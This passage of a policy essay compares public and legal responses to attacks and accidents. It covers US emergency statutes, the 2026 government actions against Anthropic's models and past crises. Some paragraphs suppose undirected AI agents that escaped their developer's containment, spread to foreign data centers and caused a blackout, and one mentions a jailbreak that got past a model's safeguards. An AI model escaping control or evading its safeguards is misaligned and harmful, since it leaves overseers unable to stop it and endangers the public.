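People used the label less often when the culprit was unknown, and this effect was larger than the increase from a major explosion. That fits the claim that the public response depends on naming a culprit. But all the effects are modest, and the theft and publication of personal data increased use of the label about as much as an unknown culprit reduced it. If AI agents published millions of medical records, people might well treat it as a security matter before anyone knew who was behind the agents.

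The kind of culprit also affects how harshly people want to retaliate. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers. They generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and wanted a stronger response as deaths and economic losses rose. Whether the attack was domestic or international made little difference to how they judged it. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) quotes the study as also finding that pressure for a harsher response to severe attacks was especially strong if the attacker was an American citizen. Respondents evidently did not need a foreign attacker to want retaliation.

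Blaming a foreign state doesn't guarantee that the public will demand retaliation. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had entered American government agencies through SolarWinds software updates, and Washington blamed Russian intelligence. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a survey in which 42% of Americans favored offensive retaliation, whether cyber or physical, and another 42% preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds wanted offensive retaliation for a hypothetical in-person theft of personal data sponsored by Russia. Russia was the culprit in both cases, so the difference came from the kind of attack.

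These experiments have an important limit as evidence about AI accidents, because every scenario describes an attack. Even when the attacker was an "unknown actor", respondents may have assumed it was a country they already distrusted. The responses they could choose from were also mostly aimed at other countries. Jardine, Porter and Shandler offered economic, diplomatic and military measures, but not licensing a software company. The closest evidence on domestic powers concerns surveillance. Political Violence at Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes research in which even seemingly minor attacks made people more willing to give up civil liberties.

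The public may not know at first whether an incident was an accident. Georgia Tech mentions one at a Florida water plant that news reports presented as a major cyberattack but that turned out to be an employee's mistake. While people believed there was an attacker, their reaction would have been the reaction to deliberate harm that these experiments measure.

### Whom people blame when a machine does the harm

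An AI system makes it harder to decide whom to punish, because blame could fall on the system, the company that built it or the person using it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for the death of a pedestrian hit by a car that two drivers controlled together, where one or both drivers could be a machine. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues therefore expected the public to underreact to faulty AI in cars, and saw this as a reason to set safety standards through federal law instead of leaving them to juries.

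Research on hiring software found a similar effect of intent. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which either a person or an algorithm discriminated against women. Participants felt less outrage when the algorithm did it, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to motive, because people didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced and so its discrimination seemed less wrong.

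Intent may matter less when a machine causes physical injury. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to the same acts by people and by machines across dozens of scenarios. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. Machines drew harsher judgments than humans in cases of physical harm, and milder ones in cases of unfairness. A blackout that killed thirty people would count as physical harm, so a lack of intent might excuse software less than it would excuse a person.

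Experiments on business ethics have found that people judge a for-profit organization's unethical behavior more harshly than identical behavior by an individual, partly because they believe organizations do more harm even when the harm is the same. Companies are therefore plausible targets for anger even without a foreign enemy, but the hiring studies suggest that this anger weakens if the company can blame its software.

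All of this research predates AI agents that work for days on their own. The cars and algorithms it studied did narrow jobs that someone had given them. In the grid example, people would have an obvious human error to focus on, the engineers' misconfiguration of the test. With the undirected agents, the only human error would be the developer's earlier failure to contain them. Whether officials could treat the agents as an enemy is a separate question.

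### Anger after accidents

An obvious objection to this argument is that accidents can also make people furious for years. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 fed public distrust of nuclear power for decades. In June 2017 an accidental fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in London, and survivors and bereaved families were still campaigning years later.

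Grenfell is hard to class as purely an accident, though, because a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that companies that sold cladding and insulation for the tower had deliberately misled the market about fire safety. Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to an AI accident. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Part of the anger was over what Boeing had known and had not told pilots. Lawyers separate purpose from recklessness and negligence, but the public can be nearly as angry at a company that knew of a danger and kept quiet as at one that meant to do harm. Neither these companies nor the chief executive in Ames and Fiske's first experiment was anyone's enemy.

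People angry about an attack want retaliation, and their anger can even help the government. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* found that Americans who saw simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure became angrier and trusted the government more. People angry about an accident usually want prosecutions, compensation and stricter rules, and they are often angry with the officials who approved the product. Parliament's Building Safety Act of 2022 created a regulator for high-rise buildings in England, and Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft in late 2020. Both responses gave civilian regulators more power over companies, as the form claim predicts. Neither was quick, and the British law came nearly five years after the fire.

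Some of that delay comes from finding out what the company knew. Investigators may need months to obtain and read an AI developer's test results, internal messages and logs of what its agents did. Early reports would probably describe an accident. If the records then showed that managers had ignored a warning about the test setup, the public would learn of the wrongdoing long after power was restored and the event had stopped leading the news.

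## Which emergency powers require a foreign threat?

Public anger at a company does not give a president legal power over it. Officials need a statute, and many of the strongest American emergency statutes apply only to threats from abroad. Congress limited them this way largely to protect people at home, because American residents and companies have constitutional rights that foreign governments lack, such as notice and a hearing. Those rights still apply when the country has an enemy overseas. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

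The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency and does not define the term. But a declaration only makes available the powers in other statutes, and each of those has its own conditions, including any requirement of a foreign threat.

### Powers aimed at foreigners

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze property and block transactions. The president can use these powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". If an American company's faulty test blacked out several American states, the threat would not meet the foreign-source condition.

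The undirected agents are a harder case. Since many of their machines were abroad, government lawyers could argue that a substantial part of the threat was also abroad. The president could then forbid Americans to deal with the companies renting out those machines. But this would give officials little power over the developer, because the act covers only property and transactions in which a foreigner has an interest.

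Surveillance law has a similar limit. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security, but left open whether the same rule applies to foreign powers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 follows that distinction by having a special court approve a wiretap if there is probable cause that the target is "a foreign power or an agent of a foreign power". In an emergency the attorney general can start listening before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days.

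Neither description fits an American AI developer. Investigators would normally need a criminal wiretap order, which requires probable cause of a crime. An honest mistake may not be a crime. The owner of a hacked computer can also let the police monitor a trespasser on it, but the legal definition of a trespasser begins with "a person", so it may not cover an AI agent.

The rules on military force depend less on the attacker's nationality than on whether there has been an attack. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 refers to an "attack upon the United States". Neither phrase mentions foreigners, but it is hard to call an engineer's mistake an attack. International lawyers also disagree about whether the attacker has to be a state. The United States has long claimed a right to strike groups such as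 al-Qaeda in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them. Applying that claim to escaped AI agents could mean striking a friendly country's data center, even if its owner did not know what customers were running there. Asking the owner to switch off the machines would be easier and more likely to work.

Export controls require a foreign recipient. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Unlike with sanctions, the company ordered to comply is often American and may have done nothing wrong.

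### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the word "adversary"

Two further statutes let officials exclude a supplier from government systems, and in 2026 the Pentagon used both against an American AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the military use them but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on February 24 to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions.

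Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company under both statutes.

One of them, section 3252 of the military title of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. Congress wrote it in 2010 because it worried about a globalized computer industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She read the provision as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she held that a vendor does not become an adversary by insisting on its terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.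 Section 3252 lacks the usual protections for contractors, and Lin suggested this was presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without due process rights.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that the act requires no bad motive and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might redesign Claude so that it would not perform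 national security functions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", pointed to deceptive and subversive acts. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

The company's conduct therefore met one test but not the other, and an important reason was the difference between "an adversary" and "any person." Free speech and due process also mattered, since Lin ruled on both and the appeals court rejected Anthropic's arguments on both.

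Both decisions may still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

A foreign war also seems to have helped the government, though the 2018 act doesn't require one. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict".

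The majority's reading could make the 2018 act useful after some AI failures, because officials don't have to prove hostility. But the judges were considering a company's deliberate choices about how to train its model, and a pure accident is hard to describe as manipulation. The act also only lets officials remove the product from government systems and contractors' work for the government, so the company can go on selling it to everyone else.

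### Powers that need no foreign source

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the broadest trigger. It lets presidents make companies put government orders first when doing so is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and Congress has since widened "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Trump used the act to get ventilators made in 2020. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act that made developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

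After the blackout, a president could probably use the act to put an AI company's engineers and computers to work on tracing the agents. But the act is mainly meant to make companies produce things, and officials would have to stretch it to make one stop.

The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, barely depends on a disaster's cause. A "major disaster" includes any sufficiently damaging fire, flood or explosion, "regardless of cause". A blackout isn't on that list, but the president can declare an "emergency" whenever states need federal help. Such a declaration would fund generators and shelters but give officials no authority over the company.

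The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication in a "state or threat of war". For radio, a "public peril or disaster" is enough. Lawyers disagree about how far either power extends to the internet, but a president who wanted to cut off a data center would have a better argument in a war than after an accident.

Regulators and courts can address ordinary domestic harm. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the power it used in 2026 to investigate AI companies. Victims can sue, and a judge can, within days, order a company to stop an activity if the plaintiff has a strong enough case. The main federal hacking law generally requires that someone knowingly or intentionally broke in or did damage, so it would not cover engineers who believed they were working on a simulated grid.

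Some industries have regulators with their own emergency powers. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, without having to find an attacker or prove negligence. No federal agency had an equivalent power over frontier AI models in June 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Would it reach a domestic AI company's accident? |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A threat from "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" | No, unless much of the danger had moved abroad |
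| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to a foreigner | Only by restricting foreigners' access |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | "A foreign power or an agent of a foreign power" | No |
| Military force in self-defense | An "armed attack" | No |
| Section 3252 (military suppliers) | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | No, on Judge Lin's reading |
| Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" who may manipulate a product | Possibly, but only in government systems and contracts |
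| Communications Act, wire facilities | A "state or threat of war" | No |
| Defense Production Act | "Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Yes, mainly to compel help |
| Stafford Act | States need federal help | Yes, for relief only |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | "Unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Yes, if the company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, usually after months of inquiry |

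### June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new AI models before their release. It lets the government examine powerful models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Participation was voluntary. In early August, the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not publish it.

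Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreigner anywhere could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

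Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

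That was also the stated reason. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter warned of exploitation by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

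The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

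In both accounts, the event was a weakness in an American product. Officials feared foreign use of the technique, but no foreign intelligence service had used it.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, explaining that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

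The White House sent OpenAI no such letter, but asked it to delay the broad release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step. No one has identified any legal force behind the request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products in an evening.

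### Was there no domestic tool?

The legal case for the June 12 letter was weak enough to suggest that officials were using a poorly suited power because they lacked a better one. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an "unprecedented use of export control laws". The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the software itself. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. In addition, the military intelligence rule applies to named countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner in the world.

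The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best available reply, which rests on distillation, meaning training one AI model on the outputs of another. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology. The essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the export rules do not treat the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology as its release. It also argues that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have been an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred the president from using that act to control "informational materials".

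No court settled the matter. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the Commerce Department may have no choice but to send private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. The bills before Congress support this. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give the department emergency authority over models that present "an imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsors would be unlikely to have proposed this if the department already clearly had that power.

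Officials may have had other reasons for using an export letter. It is fast and confidential, and the department can send one without a hearing or public comment, so officials might have preferred it even to a domestic power with proper procedures. Hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Or officials may simply have been worried about foreign misuse, which would have made an export rule a natural choice. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to state its legal authority for such orders and its standard for judging a model dangerous.

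The lack of a domestic power is probably most of the explanation, because the government wanted a product withdrawn and had no ordinary way to order that. Whatever the motive, officials quickly found a legal route within the existing statutes that required only a plausible foreign user, not a foreign culprit.

That route suits a company that runs its models on its own computers and has customers worldwide. It would not work for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because people already have copies and the export rules exempt much published software. It would also do little about the undirected agents in the blackout, since a license requirement on their developer would not stop the escaped copies.

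## Have governments reorganized after shocks that no enemy caused?

A government that lacks a power it wants can ask lawmakers for it, and is usually most likely to get it just after a shock. American history has enough such cases to compare shocks caused by an enemy with those that weren't.

Foreign adversaries were behind the Sputnik launch of 1957 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, but not the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the COVID-19 pandemic or the CrowdStrike software outage of 2024. Many politicians still blamed China for the pandemic. The useful points of comparison are the cause, who got the blame, how soon a new institution appeared, how much the government spent, which agency took charge and which changes lasted.

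### A rival's satellite

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4, 1957, without hurting anyone. Van Atta, in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, judges that Sputnik was not a particularly significant technical achievement in retrospect but had a massive psychological and political impact. The rocket frightened people because many Americans took the launch as proof that the Soviets had a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

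President Eisenhower tried to calm the public about Sputnik. According to NASA's history of its origins, he told reporters on October 9 that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. Privately, his administration saw an advantage in the launch, because it hoped to fly spy satellites over other countries and none had protested when Sputnik crossed their borders. Leading Democrats instead raised the alarm. Senator Richard Russell said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch.

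Eisenhower's public approval did not rally after Sputnik. Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* put it at 59% in September 1957, 57% in mid-October, 60% in early January and 48% in late March, the lowest of his presidency. The country was in a recession, so Sputnik probably explains only part of that fall. But on April 2, the day after interviews for the 48% poll ended, Eisenhower asked Congress to create a civilian space agency. Members of both parties supported a response without rallying behind the president, and the opposition's criticism was a large part of what pushed him to act.

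The first new institutions came within a year of Sputnik. Eisenhower appointed a science adviser, James Killian, five weeks after the launch. On February 7, 1958, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run advanced military research. NASA opened on October 1. It records that it started with about $340 million and 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from an aviation research agency dating from the First World War. The campaign for a national space program also gained impetus from a domestic failure in December 1957, when an American rocket carrying a small test satellite rose about a yard, fell back and exploded.

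Having an enemy did not make the US space program military. Killian told Eisenhower that many scientists strongly opposed Pentagon control because they feared it would limit research to military aims. S. Paul Johnston, who advised on the question, warned that ARPA's secrecy rules would hinder international science. Eisenhower was reluctant to pay for a race. He said he would rather have a good Redstone, an army missile, than hit the moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". NASA nevertheless describes its creation as a matter of national security.

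The education act is the best evidence in any of the five cases that an enemy helps a government act. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee on education, suggested that a bill already under consideration would have a better chance as a defense measure, according to the U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*. The bill's sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Earlier bills for federal aid to education had passed the Senate in three Congresses and died in the House, according to a Senate history page discussed by Srigyan (2021) in *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. The renamed bill became law in September 1958 and authorized roughly $1 billion over four years. McClure was recalling his own idea, so he may have overrated it, and the bill differed from its predecessors in more than name. Still,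 Congress passed it within eleven months of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, after resisting federal money for education for years.

### Security agencies after September 11

The September 11 attacks fit the common explanation most closely. Al-Qaeda had a well-known leader, a base in Afghanistan and a record of killing Americans. Within three days Congress approved $40 billion in emergency spending and authorized military force. George W. Bush announced a White House Office of Homeland Security on September 20 and signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, when his approval rating was still close to its record high. The act made it easier for criminal investigators and intelligence officers to share information and widened the government's powers to wiretap suspects and obtain records. In November Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to take over airport screening from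 private contractors.

The largest change took longer. Bush opposed a cabinet department for homeland security until June 2002, and Congress then argued for months over the employment rights of the new department's staff. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, almost 18 months after the attacks, with about 180,000 people from 22 existing agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Secret Service.

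Much of this had been proposed before the attacks. A commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a homeland security agency early in 2001 and got little response. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Bill Clinton asked for broader wiretap powers, but Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the next year. The Patriot Act contained several similar powers. Congress may have acted differently in 2001 because al-Qaeda was foreign and the Oklahoma City bomber was American, but the 2001 attacks also killed nearly 18 times as many people, and control of Congress and the presidency had changed in between.

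Congress set up the independent commission on the attacks only in November 2002, more than a year after it had granted the new powers. The commission's 2004 report led to another reorganization, which put a director of national intelligence over the spy agencies. The Department of Homeland Security and the airport screeners are still in place, as is most of the Patriot Act, though a few of its surveillance provisions lapsed in 2020.

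### A reactor accident

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, with what Kemeny called "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction" (*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, 1979). A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. Nobody died, and little radiation escaped.

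Two weeks later President Carter appointed a 12-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. That was faster than anything Eisenhower created after Sputnik, though an inquiry is easier to start than an agency. Carter's approval rating did not rally either. Gallup measured it at 42% in the last week of March, 40% in early April and 37% in early May, though inflation and gasoline shortages were also hurting him.

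The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which reported on October 30, blamed the plant's operators, its owner and the equipment supplier, as well as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licensed reactors. It found that the NRC could not pursue safety effectively in its existing form and proposed replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator.

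Carter announced his response on December 7, in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (1979). He kept the NRC's five commissioners but proposed giving their chairman more authority, including the power to act alone in an emergency. He told the NRC to speed up its program to place a federal inspector at every reactor site. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took charge of emergency planning outside the plants. FEMA had opened four days after the accident, but Carter had proposed it the year before. The NRC paused new licenses, and Carter asked it to finish its reforms within six months.

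Carter also cited a foreign threat in the speech as a reason to limit the response to the accident. Iranians had seized the American embassy in Tehran a month earlier, and he argued that dependence on foreign oil left the country without "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes two tracks of reform, one federal and one inside the industry. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards, inspects plants and accredits training. They had a strong motive, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country. The Three Mile Island cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, most of which came from the owner, its customers and insurers, and other utilities.

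These changes lasted. Ten years later the NRC was still reporting on its progress with the commission's recommendations, and the resident inspectors and the industry's institute still exist. J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, wrote in *Three Mile Island* that the accident was the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (Just Security, 2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American utilities had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s because of rising costs and slowing demand for electricity.

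### Vaccines and the Pentagon

American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about whether the coronavirus had spread from animals or escaped from a Chinese laboratory, but they agreed that nobody had developed it as a weapon. Under either explanation, the pandemic was not an attack by an adversary.

The White House set up a coronavirus task force in January 2020. In May the government created Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon to speed up vaccines. Gustave Perna, an army general, ran its logistics, and Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led its science. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Warp Speed shortened this by doing key steps at the same time. Companies began large-scale manufacturing during trials, and the government bore much of the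 risk that a vaccine would fail and its doses be wasted.

By October 15 the government had committed more than $10 billion to six vaccine candidates. The total later passed $30 billion, including purchases, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December, seven months after the program began. Congress also passed a relief law worth more than $2 trillion, with no votes against it in the Senate.

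President Trump and many other Republicans blamed China, but emergency funding came first. Trump signed an $8.3 billion spending bill on March 6, ten days before he first used the phrase "Chinese virus" on Twitter. The blame led mainly to other measures, such as Trump's announcement at the end of May that the United States would leave the World Health Organization because, he said, China controlled it. Warp Speed's contracts and trials would have made as much sense if the virus had emerged in the United States.

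The pandemic is the hardest of the five cases to reconcile with the necessity claim. Officials treated it as a national security matter, gave the military a leading role and spent more on a single technology in a few months than Washington normally spends in years.

GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) describes how the Warp Speed partnership changed its name and then dissolved, leaving its work to the health department. A draft of an earlier GAO report had warned that the department lacked a clear timeline for taking over and had not made sure it had enough staff. In August 2025 the department canceled almost $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had made. If responses without an enemy tend to last at least as long as others, as the form claim predicts, Warp Speed is a clear exception.

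### A faulty update

CrowdStrike is an American company whose software monitors computers for signs of hacking. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a routine update describing new threats to look for. The update contained one more input than the software had rules for, and the company's checks missed the mismatch. The software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, so its failure crashed the entire computer. This happened to about 8.5 million Windows machines.

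Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries and some emergency call systems failed. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate that the outage had affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and caused $5.4 billion in losses. By July 29, about 99% of the affected systems were working again.

The congressional hearing in that record took place in September, two months after the outage. *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec on global outage* (Office of Rep. Morgan Luttrell, 2024) reports that it was the only one then scheduled. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes in front of Congress over huge global IT outage* describes the lawmakers' tone as sympathetic. Swalwell gave part of the reason when he said the country needed CrowdStrike to succeed because its customers' security depended on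 it.

Members of both parties accepted that the CrowdStrike outage was not an attack, but the Republicans still talked about attackers. The subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked people to imagine what a skilled nation-state could do if a routine update could cause this much disruption. The full committee's chairman, Mark Green, quoted the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who had called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us". CrowdStrike's witness, Adam Meyers, also apologized and then turned to the threats from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. Mentioning foreign rivals was not enough to produce mobilization, and no new agency, significant new law or large sum of money followed.

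The only federal investigation to attract much notice concerned Delta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the airline took much longer than its competitors to recover from the outage, and that within days the transportation secretary opened an inquiry into how it was treating passengers. The department had legal authority over airlines but not over security software. It closed the case in June 2026 without penalties, although the disruption had affected 1.3 million Delta customers, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026).

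Changes came from the companies. CrowdStrike added checks to its updates, and Microsoft met security firms to discuss moving more security software out of the Windows kernel. Computer Weekly reports that CrowdStrike's share price fell 36% in two weeks but had more than recovered a year later.

### Does an enemy determine the kind of institution?

Only two of the five cases, September 11 and Three Mile Island, fit a pattern in which a shock with an enemy leads to security agencies and a shock without one leads to regulators and money for repair. The other three fit badly. Sputnik led to a military research agency, but also to a civilian space agency and federal student loans. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government put a general in charge of vaccine deliveries. The CrowdStrike outage did not lead to a regulator for security software, as the pattern would predict.

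The presence or absence of an enemy did not reliably decide what kind of agency responded to Sputnik or COVID-19, which counts against part of the form claim. Officials seem to have chosen agencies mostly for practical reasons. The Pentagon could sign large contracts quickly and move goods around the country, which a vaccine program needed. Scientists would have been less willing to work for a space program that the Pentagon ran.

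The two responses also differed less in speed than we would expect if mobilization required a foreign adversary. McElroy created ARPA four months after Sputnik, and Operation Warp Speed began three and a half months after the government declared a public health emergency.

Having an existing agency or plan to build on may matter more than having an enemy to blame. NASA was largely an older agency with a new name, Hart and Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency before the September 11 attacks, and FEMA was about to open when the Three Mile Island reactor failed. After the CrowdStrike outage, officials had no agency to expand, because none was responsible for checking security software before it reached millions of computers. Much the same was true of AI models in June 2026.

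### Other cases and the scale of harm

People remember Sputnik and September 11 partly because so much followed them, so using them as examples makes enemies look more effective at prompting governments to act than they are. After the SolarWinds breach, which Washington blamed on Russian intelligence, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board and told it to examine the breach, but it never did. According to ProPublica, the Department of Homeland Security decided that others had already studied the attack closely, and the board had no full-time staff, subpoena power or dedicated funding. The board later began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies. The Trump administration disbanded the board in early 2025, which derailed the inquiry, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy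 and national security*.

These breaches are a better comparison for the CrowdStrike outage than September 11 is, because all three involved software and none caused deaths that the public could see. The breaches had foreign culprits and led to some sanctions and extra money for cybersecurity, so having an enemy to blame may have made some difference. But they led to nothing like a new department, so software failures may draw a weak response whoever causes them.

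But some events without an adversary brought very large responses. Congress approved more than $62 billion within ten days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, compared with $40 billion after September 11. Most of it was for relief and repair, which fits the pattern. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Japan created a new nuclear regulator within 18 months. Germany, where the accident harmed nobody, decided within three months to close all of its reactors.

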